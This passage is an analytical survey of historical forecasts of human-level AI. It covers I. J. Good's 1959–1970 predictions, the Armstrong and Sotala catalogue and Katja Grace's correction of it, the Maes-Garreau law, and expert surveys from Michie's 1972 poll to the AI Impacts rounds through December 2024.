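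McCarthy's range of 1982 to 2477 was partly a joke, but it also reflected his views. He had ruled out the next five years, and he thought progress depended on ideas that nobody could schedule. If he thought the answer was equally likely to be near 5, 50 or 500 years, the middle of his range on that logarithmic scale is 50 years, or 2027. He never gave that date, and calling him a good forecaster because of it would read too much into a remark to a journalist.

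### I. J. Good's date and price

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, forecast both when the first machine would arrive and what it would cost. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that people would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

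Good was also among the first to describe what he called an "explosion". Once engineers had a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one, the better machine could design one better still. People could then hand over every problem in science and technology to machines.

In 1962 he described how this might happen. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby's potential would cost many times more but need no new principle, and matching that of "the baby Newton" would cost only slightly more than that. People would then educate this last machine and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range of about $50 million to $5 billion.

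US consumer prices rose almost elevenfold between 1962 and 2025, and the table converts his figures accordingly.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When | Cost at the time | Cost in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, then one that can design a better one | 1972–1989 for the first | $100 million for the second | $1.1 billion |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off the "explosion" | 1978 | $50 million to $5 billion | $530 million to $53 billion |
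| 1965 | A machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | By 2000, more probably than not | Not given | Not given |
| 1970 | The same | 1984–2004 | Not given | Not given |

All four dates passed without the predicted machine being built. In the eleven years between his first and last forecasts, Good also made his central date about fifteen years later, moving it from about 1979 to 1994.

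Good's price is for the first machine and seems to include the work of developing it. It isn't comparable to Hall's $25,000 to $250,000 or Moravec's $1,000, which are prices for a computer that runs a program someone else has already paid for. The fairest comparison is with everything a developer spends before the first strong AI works. A single training run for a leading model in 2026 costs several hundred million dollars or more, which is near the bottom of Good's range. But a developer also pays for failed experiments and earlier models, and the largest companies spend billions of dollars a year on research. If one of them builds strong AI in the next few years, Good's price could turn out about right, even though his date was decades too early.

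Converting by consumer prices may also understate the project's size. Half a billion dollars was about 0.08% of the US economy in 1962, and the same share in 2025 would be around $25 billion. McCarthy's joke implies a similar sum, since the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s and 0.3 of that is roughly $11 billion in 2025 dollars.

Good's date and price were incompatible if Moravec was even roughly right about the brain's computing power. The best supercomputer of 1978, the Cray-1, cost about $8 million and could do at most 160 million operations per second. Adjusted for inflation, Good's $500 million was about $1.1 billion by then, enough to buy about 135 Crays. Their combined speed would have been less than 1/4,000 of Moravec's estimate for the brain and less than 1/400 of Hall's lower one. Ten times the budget would not have closed the gap under either estimate. Good wrote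 long before Moravec's estimate, but the shortage of computing power alone was probably enough to make his forecast fail, even if someone had found the right program.

Unlike most later forecasters, he expected a cheap ultraintelligent machine to follow the first one almost immediately. He thought the first would design its own economical successor, so a single expensive machine would be enough. Computer prices since 1978 can't test that idea, because people designed nearly all of those computers.

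### One wave of hype, then a narrower one

Critics often say that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines, so people should discount the latest promises. Muehlhauser checked this by reading histories of the field and original sources. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early forecasts had embarrassed the field.

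The early 1980s brought a second boom, but it mostly involved expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to one narrow kind of decision. The computer maker DEC used one called R1 to help configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Sales of AI products and services grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

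These machines were fully commercial, since companies paid for them because of the work they did. They were nowhere near strong AI, and their makers mostly didn't claim they were. In 1984 *Fortune* called them the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but the same article warned that they showed fewer signs of intelligence than wartime code-breaking programs, and that systems better than human experts would be rare. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" that year, at a panel where senior figures warned that excessive expectations could end in disaster.

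The published forecasts support Muehlhauser's reading. The collection he used has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with expert systems. But contractors compiled the collection from forecasts that were easy to find, so three is probably an undercount. Historians also disagree about when the mood changed. Some date the first AI winter from funding cuts around 1973, while the AI scientist Nils Nilsson described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

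If Muehlhauser is right, experts have had one big failure in forecasting strong AI, not several, so their record is a weaker reason to dismiss new forecasts than critics suppose. He wrote in 2016, before the current boom, and called his study incomplete and non-systematic.

### What the sceptics got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most important early critic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that early successes on simple problems didn't mean researchers were on the way to general intelligence. People notice what matters in a situation without checking every possibility, and they understand ambiguous words from context. Dreyfus thought programmers couldn't reproduce this by writing explicit rules.

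Muehlhauser expected the report to be unconvincing but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also judged it very prescient. They compared it with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which McCarthy, Minsky and others hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in a summer. They found that the philosopher, an outsider to the field, was right, even though the computer scientists should have been more reliable by every sensible measure.

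Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day, but he often wrote as if his argument applied to all digital computers. Language models contradict that broader claim, because they run on digital computers and routinely handle ambiguous sentences. Their success still fits his criticism of rules written by programmers, since they rely instead on patterns learned from huge amounts of text. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented the report, and his hostile tone gave them an easy excuse.

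Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, was a sceptic within the field. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult for computers. He suspected that efficient machines for such problems would need a different design, in which no single component had a simple function and many components did each job together. This describes modern neural networks well, since it is rarely possible to say what a single connection does. He also pointed out that brains do many things in parallel, while the computers of his time did one thing after another. Today's AI chips get much of their speed from working in parallel.

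Two years later he wrote that first-rate translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, and that this might take some time. He expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells in the next decade or two. Both forecasts were good, but he was too hopeful about heuristic programs, for which he predicted remarkable advances within ten or twenty years.

Later systems overcame one of Shannon's main doubts. He thought that even with ten billion artificial neurons, researchers wouldn't know how to connect them to imitate a brain, and that a computer could imitate something only if a person described it exactly. Shannon was right that nobody could write such a description, but language models don't need one, because training adjusts their connections automatically until they predict their examples well.

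Not every sceptic had reasons as good as Shannon's, so scepticism alone was no reason to trust a forecaster. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that one of Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence, and that translation needed an intuition that computers could never have. Muehlhauser found these arguments so weak that he stopped reading after four chapters.

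A careful non-expert could still have resisted the hype. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, debated McCarthy and Minsky at the 1961 event where Shannon spoke. When Minsky offered to bet, with no deadline, that an IBM 704 would eventually read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after 40. He admits that he can't be sure, because he can't forget how the next fifty years turned out.

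### Why these cases can mislead

People remember these forecasts because they were bold. Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level machines, and researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to publish a forecast. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was more cautious in 1960. He cited an Air Force study group that thought machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980, and he expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime. He added that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Few people quote this forecast, although it describes the following decades better than Simon's or Minsky's predictions do.

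The famous failed forecasts by Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy are also closer to one shared mistake than to four separate ones, because the forecasters influenced one another. All four took part in the Dartmouth workshop, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism.

These cases also don't show how well anyone judged probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and most of the early predictions carried no probability at all. Good came closest to giving one in 1965, when he called an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 "more probable than not". If he meant 60%, he would have expected to be wrong four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement.

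## Catalogues of published predictions

Famous predictions are a poor sample, so some researchers have tried to collect every prediction they could find. The best-known collection came from the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the results in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* and concluded that experts and amateurs gave much the same dates, and that both tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The first conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet column, but the second has held up a little better.

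### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Wang and Potter found 257 predictions made since 1950. Many had no date, since the collection included philosophical claims, such as the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 could be read as forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. In one of these, from 2011, Hall (presumably J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute) predicted that within a decade AIs would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions.

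Very few forecasters had given a year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving, so Armstrong read extracts and reduced each forecast to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. He counted a whole survey as one prediction and used the median respondent's date. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker machine or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

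These rules can move a date by decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who say "about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. Armstrong knew that others might read the statements differently, so when he released the data in *AI timeline prediction data*, he invited people to make their own estimates. He also admitted that the list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert's and no longer believed.

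The 95 dates leave out anyone who thought AI was impossible. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, found no forecast made before the 1990s for a date more than fifty years away. He explained that early sceptics tended to say "never", which gave him no date to plot, while later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two". The early part of the catalogue therefore makes opinion at the time look more optimistic than it was.

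### A cluster at 16 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala divided the 95 forecasts into 62 by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts". Of these, 21 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 non-expert forecasts (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing.

The forecasts cluster between 15 and 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 in that window. Twelve looked more than 75 years ahead, and if the other 83 had been spread evenly over 75 years, about 11 would have fallen in the window. A preference for round numbers may explain some of the excess, since the window includes both "20 years" and "25 years". But almost two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside it, so "always 15 to 25 years away" is a poor description of what most people predicted.

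The dates also varied widely, and expert forecasts were commonly fifty years apart. Armstrong and colleagues later reported a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, leaving out dates after 2100. At most a few of these forecasts can be right, whenever strong AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at any dates. Research on expert judgement has found that experts do best at repetitive tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast strong AI almost never get this feedback, because no such machine has existed. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", progress that comes from work and money, from "insight". Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will have the insight needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has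 been unproven since the nineteenth century. Someone who predicts AI from the price of computers is treating it as grind.

This argument doesn't depend on the division into experts and non-experts, which is fortunate, because the division was wrong.

### The misread column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had probably misread the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. It was one of eight columns recording how each forecaster had reached a date, including "causal model" and "outside view". Exactly 62 forecasts were marked in that column, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala thought this must be the explanation, and both he and Armstrong accepted that the finding was an error.

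"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without further justification, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who built a model to support a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AGI, were listed as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose article about Shakey had many errors, was listed as an expert. Five people, including Moravec, Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. Those five accounted for only just over a tenth of the data, and Grace found about ten obviously misplaced entries in all, but she thought the grouping was too muddled to show much about experts.

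Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the mistake in 2014, writing that expert and non-expert forecasts did not differ. The comparison actually found that people who cited reasons gave about the same dates as people who didn't, perhaps because the same forecaster mentions reasons on one occasion and leaves them out on another.

Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, sorted by occupation. The table gives his percentages, which Grace published with her correction. Its last column gives the counts that best fit those percentages and the group sizes AI Impacts reports.

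| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Probable counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly tended to predict 10 to 25 years. This overstates the tendency among AI researchers outside AGI. Only about a quarter of them chose that range, which is wider than the original one, and nearly as many predicted more than 75 years. The stereotype fits AGI researchers and futurists much better.

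The groups look different, as Grace suspected, but they are tiny. If the counts in the table are right and the two kinds of researcher thought alike, chance alone would put AGI researchers at least this far ahead about one time in nine. So the corrected data remove the evidence that expertise doesn't change people's forecasts, but they don't prove that it does.

### What was left after cleaning

AI Impacts also cleaned the list by removing survey results, duplicates, forecasts that weren't about general AI, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It then added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed, which left 65. It recorded the earliest date by which each forecaster had implied that AI was more likely than not, rather than Armstrong's midpoints. The median date by this measure was 2037, while Armstrong's method gave 2030 both before and after the cleaning.

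AGI researchers who made forecasts from 2000 onwards had a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. This isn't surprising, since people who expect AGI to take a century have little reason to make a career of it. The median was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but each of those two groups had only six people.

The six forecasts from before 1980 were all shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole list. If each independently had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is one in 64, or 1.6%. But the early forecasters were not independent, so this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests that the pioneers were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that a survey from the early 1970s, with about ten times as many respondents, found much less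 optimism.

Later entries have the same weakness. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If members of a group borrow dates from each other, 65 forecasts may represent far fewer separate judgements.

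Published forecasts may also skew early because people choose whether to publish them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide for an online discussion of AI forecasting, explains that people rarely write books about how exciting things are not going to happen for a while. To measure the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of similar people and concluded that the statements predicted AI about a decade earlier. Three surveys gave dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. The real gap could be larger, because someone who says that AI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it by 2040, whereas most of the surveys asked directly for the date with a 50% chance.

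### Do people predict AI just before they die?

A popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope AI will arrive in time to save them. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk in 1993 about people who expected to upload their minds into computers. She had plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn 70, and the two matched. She didn't keep the data, so nobody can check the match.

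Kelly (2007), an editor at *Wired* magazine, turned Maes's observation into a general law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine, and in half of them the predictor would live to see it. But he assumed that everyone would live to 100, which makes the law much easier to satisfy.

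Armstrong and Sotala looked for a stricter pattern, in which the predicted dates cluster around the predictor's expected death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. Chance might produce nearly as many, since about 18% would have fallen in that window if the predicted dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after.

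The looser version did no better. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, someone, apparently Sotala, found that 31 of 65 forecasts put the arrival of AI before the forecaster's 80th birthday. The figure was 19 of 46 when only each person's first forecast was counted.

Age provides another test of the Maes-Garreau law. If people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their lives, a 30-year-old should predict it in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and how far off people predicted human-level AI to be (a correlation of −0.017, where −1 would match the law perfectly), so wishful thinking about death explains very little of these forecasts. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that the law may still hold for mind uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly. Maes's original sample consisted of people who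 predicted uploading.

### Why failed forecasts look short

Armstrong and Sotala found 15 forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012. They plotted how many years ahead each of these forecasts had placed the arrival of AI, and the graph looked much like the graphs for all the other forecasts. They took this as a sign that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

Censoring is the problem, because a 10-year forecast made in 1990 had time to fail by 2012 and a 30-year forecast made that year did not. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three new people forecast when strong AI will arrive, one saying in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30, and that it hasn't arrived by 2012.

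| Made in | 10-year forecast | 20-year forecast | 30-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed in 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 |
| 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 |
| 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 | Open until 2040 |

The six failed forecasts were for an average of less than 17 years ahead, compared with 20 years for all twelve and more than 23 for those still open. Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 years were equally common throughout, but a critic who saw only the failures would think forecasters had been unusually impatient.

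So if people's forecasting habits stay the same, failed forecasts should cover shorter periods than the full set. In the example, three failures are 10-year forecasts, two are 20-year and one is 30-year. For the full set to have the same proportions, the 2010 group would need at least nine people, with six saying 10 years, three saying 20 and nobody saying 30. A close match would therefore suggest that newer forecasters differ from older ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. AI Impacts made this objection with a similar example.

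Armstrong had partly anticipated it, noting that the failed forecasts included no very long ones and arguing that this was because nobody made any in the early decades. His argument covers forecasts of a century, but not a 25-year forecast made in 1995, which had not yet come due in 2012. The likeness proves very little either way, because there were only 15 failed forecasts and the comparison was made by eye.

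Comparing forecasts by when people made them avoids the problem, because it includes forecasts whose dates haven't passed. AI Impacts split its list at 2000 and found that forecasters in both groups placed AI a similar number of years ahead. The share expecting AI within a given number of years never differed between the groups by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is better evidence that forecasting habits persisted, but people made most of the forecasts within twenty years of each other, so similar answers aren't surprising.

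### How many have come due

Fifteen of the original 95 forecasts had passed their dates by 2012. The median date is 2030, so at most 47 can have earlier dates. The number due by the end of December 2026 is therefore between 15 and 47, and 30 to 40 is a reasonable guess if the remaining dates before 2030 are spread fairly evenly. Older forecasts are more likely to have come due. Those that AI Impacts lists from before 2000 have a median date of 2024, so at least half have come due, whereas the median for later forecasts is 2042.

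Strong AI doesn't exist yet, so every forecast of it whose date has passed has failed. But Armstrong also included a few forecasts of weaker machines, so a passed date doesn't always mean a failed forecast. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, thought that "human-level AI" could mean anything from a near-perfect copy of a person to software that does a job more cheaply. Someone who predicted a machine that could hold a conversation by 2025 was arguably right.

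Newer catalogues have the same difficulty. A reader commenting on *2025 in AI predictions*, a list compiled by the blogger jessicata, objected to a forecast for late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast sounded like a promise of Nobel-worthy discoveries, but the reader thought it meant only tasks that a prizewinner could do in hours or days.

Even 40 clear failures would not be 40 separate pieces of evidence, because they would all have failed for the same reason, that strong AI has not arrived. Until it does, every forecast that comes due must fail. If it arrives in 2030, slightly under half of the 95 forecasts will have been too early and the rest on time or too late, as one would hope from an unbiased group. If it arrives in 2070, most will have been far too early.

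### Always twenty years away?

Forecasts made before and after 2000 put strong AI similarly far away, which supports the complaint that the date keeps receding. People who repeat the complaint usually also mean that nobody should believe the forecasts, but that doesn't follow, because a sensible forecaster can give the same answer for decades. Suppose someone gives strong AI a 3% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 23 years is about 50%, so the median forecast is 23 years. If it hasn't arrived ten years later and the forecaster still thinks 3% is right, the median forecast is still 23 years, and the predicted date has moved back by ten.

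A forecaster who still predicts strong AI in the same number of years as a decade earlier has learned nothing from the research done in between. AI Impacts counts this pattern as some evidence that people aren't responding to events. Grace looked for the reasoning behind the published dates, found little, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions.

Since 2012, at least one large group has broken the pattern of always predicting AGI in about twenty years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Their median forecast had fallen from 50 years away to seven. These forecasts answer one carefully defined question, so they can't simply be added to a catalogue of public statements. But the median must have passed through the 15-to-25-year range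 as it fell, and a critic could then have mistaken it for another "always twenty years away" prediction.

The best test would follow the same people over time. Someone who predicted 2030 in 2010 might still predict 2030 in 2026, or might now predict 2046, which is again 20 years away. Good moved his central date later, while Kurzweil has kept his at 2029. AI Impacts removed repeat forecasts made within ten years of each other so that a few frequent forecasters wouldn't dominate its list. That was sensible for calculating medians, but it removed the entries that would show who had changed their dates.

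## Surveys of experts, 1972 to 2026

Everyone on a survey's list gets the same question, including people who would never publish a forecast. This removes some of the bias in catalogues of public statements, which tend to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys do. The oldest known survey about human-level AI is from 1972, so most of its answers can now be checked.

### A poll of 67 computer scientists

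*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field of machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie printed the answers only as a graph, but Muehlhauser found the percentages in another paper from the same year. Of those who answered, 27% expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote very little about the method and may not have run the poll himself.

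The 27% who predicted that level by 1992 were wrong by any reasonable definition. The expert systems of the time fell far short of that level.

Whether the 32% were right depends on what "adult human level" means. Their deadline was 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. They were arguably right if the phrase means holding a sensible conversation on almost any subject, but wrong if it means doing the full range of a person's intellectual work, which ChatGPT couldn't do.

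Researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, in which 22.3% said AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. This standard is much easier to meet than one that requires the full range of such tasks. If the 22.3% are right, the 1972 group was at most a few years too early.

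Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, thought the poll offered only about five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50, and someone who expected 60 may have rounded down. A 60-year forecast would run until 2032.

If strong AI is the standard, the 42% who said it would take more than 50 years were right, and later events can't change that. Their forecast was easy to get right because it covered both an arrival in 2030 and one a thousand years away.

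Michie seems to have had a demanding standard. He wrote that a trip to the Moon and back was much easier for a computer than a trip to the tobacconist's and back, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Household robots can't reliably run that errand in 2026. Michie thought primitive versions of a complete thinking machine were not very far off, but he declined to guess how long it would take to go from those to near-human ability. He said there was no objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop.

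### The same questions, four times

Nobody seems to have run another survey of this kind for about thirty years. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe one from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They defined it as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, a lower standard than AI Impacts later used.

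The best record of how opinion has changed is the series of surveys that Katja Grace has led for AI Impacts, because it uses nearly identical questions each time. In 2016 and 2022 her team wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 to those who had published in six conferences and journals. Another group repeated the survey in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that group changed the definition of HLMI, so its dates aren't comparable.

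The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The dates in the table are the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance.

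| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In eight years the forecast for HLMI went from 45 years away to 18. The forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether the larger sample explained the change and found that respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest.

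Forecasts for nearer events changed much less. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. It is odd that, after a year of fast progress, the forecast for a distant event moved 13 years earlier while those for the steps toward it moved so little. Perhaps researchers felt that AI in general was speeding up but had little idea which tasks it would be able to do first.

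The low response rates matter less than they seem to. Grace, in *FAQ*, explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that her team paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were still only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner. Portfolio reports that the survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Both gaps probably make the survey's dates a little too late.

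### Why 2047 and 2116?

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is puzzling, since full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the combined forecasts are inconsistent even though no individual had to give inconsistent answers.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions drew different answers, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation came after several questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and one that asked people to think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated.

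The assumption about science probably explains little, since a 69-year delay would require a very pessimistic view of the coming century. The questions about jobs are a better explanation, because someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery is likely to be more cautious than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract.

Some of the gap may also come from how AI Impacts combined the answers. The respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a difference of only ten years. The dates are much further apart at 50%, where the results depend more on the method of combining answers.

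AI Impacts collects three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and then averages everyone's curves. Half the respondents usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If one of them gave full automation a 20% chance of happening within 50 years, the year for a 50% chance comes only from the fitted curve, and may be well into the next century. The curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that full automation may never happen.

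Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Averaging curves, for example, gives a sceptical minority a lot of influence. If two researchers give even odds of HLMI by 2040 and a third gives a 5% chance, the median researcher's date is 2040. But the average chance for 2040 is only 35%, so the combined forecast doesn't reach 50% until some years later.

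A different approach gives modest support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At the same speed, the median researcher's area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This extrapolation ignores any acceleration, though 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. It also treats each area separately, and a machine that does everything would need all of them to reach human level.

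### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asks for every date in two ways. It asks half the respondents, chosen at random, how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asks the others how likely HLMI is by fixed years. In 2023 the first group's answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by about 2040, and the second group's gave a 50% chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. Because the groups were chosen at random, the gap is due to the wording.

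People may be reluctant to give high numbers. Someone with only a vague idea of when HLMI will arrive can answer "20 years" to one question and "20%" to the other without noticing the conflict. Mentioning a date 50 years away may also make long waits seem more reasonable.

The 17-year difference between the two wordings is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change was still real, because both surveys used both wordings, and even the later 2023 figure of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. But differences in wording make it risky to compare surveys by different groups. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which produces earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. Their estimate of 2040 to 2050 might have been a decade or more later if they had asked for probabilities.

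### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated when AI would be able to do specific tasks, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. Each date below is mid-2016 plus the median number of years respondents gave.

| Task | 50% chance by | What happened | Result |
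|---|---|---|---|
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 2019 | People still won that year's contest against programs | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | One of the fastest robots that year folded 30 to 40 garments an hour | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players by watching the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but received data from the game | Not met as worded |
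| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 | 3 years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2025 | Robots had copied small structures | Late |
| Outscore professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 | About 5 years early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 | 3 years early |
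| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | About 25 years early |

AI learned to write essays, code and mathematical proofs sooner than researchers expected, but robots have taken much longer than expected to learn to use their hands. Forecasts for games were mixed. The Putnam result is the biggest surprise, since the best student that year scored 90. The forecast of 2050 was badly wrong, even considering that DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built the model, reported the score itself and that the model had far more computing time than the six hours students get.

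The early results for essays, code and mathematics aren't independent, because language models produced all three. The survey treated them as separate problems, but researchers who didn't foresee that one technique would work on so many kinds of text would be wrong about several of them at once.

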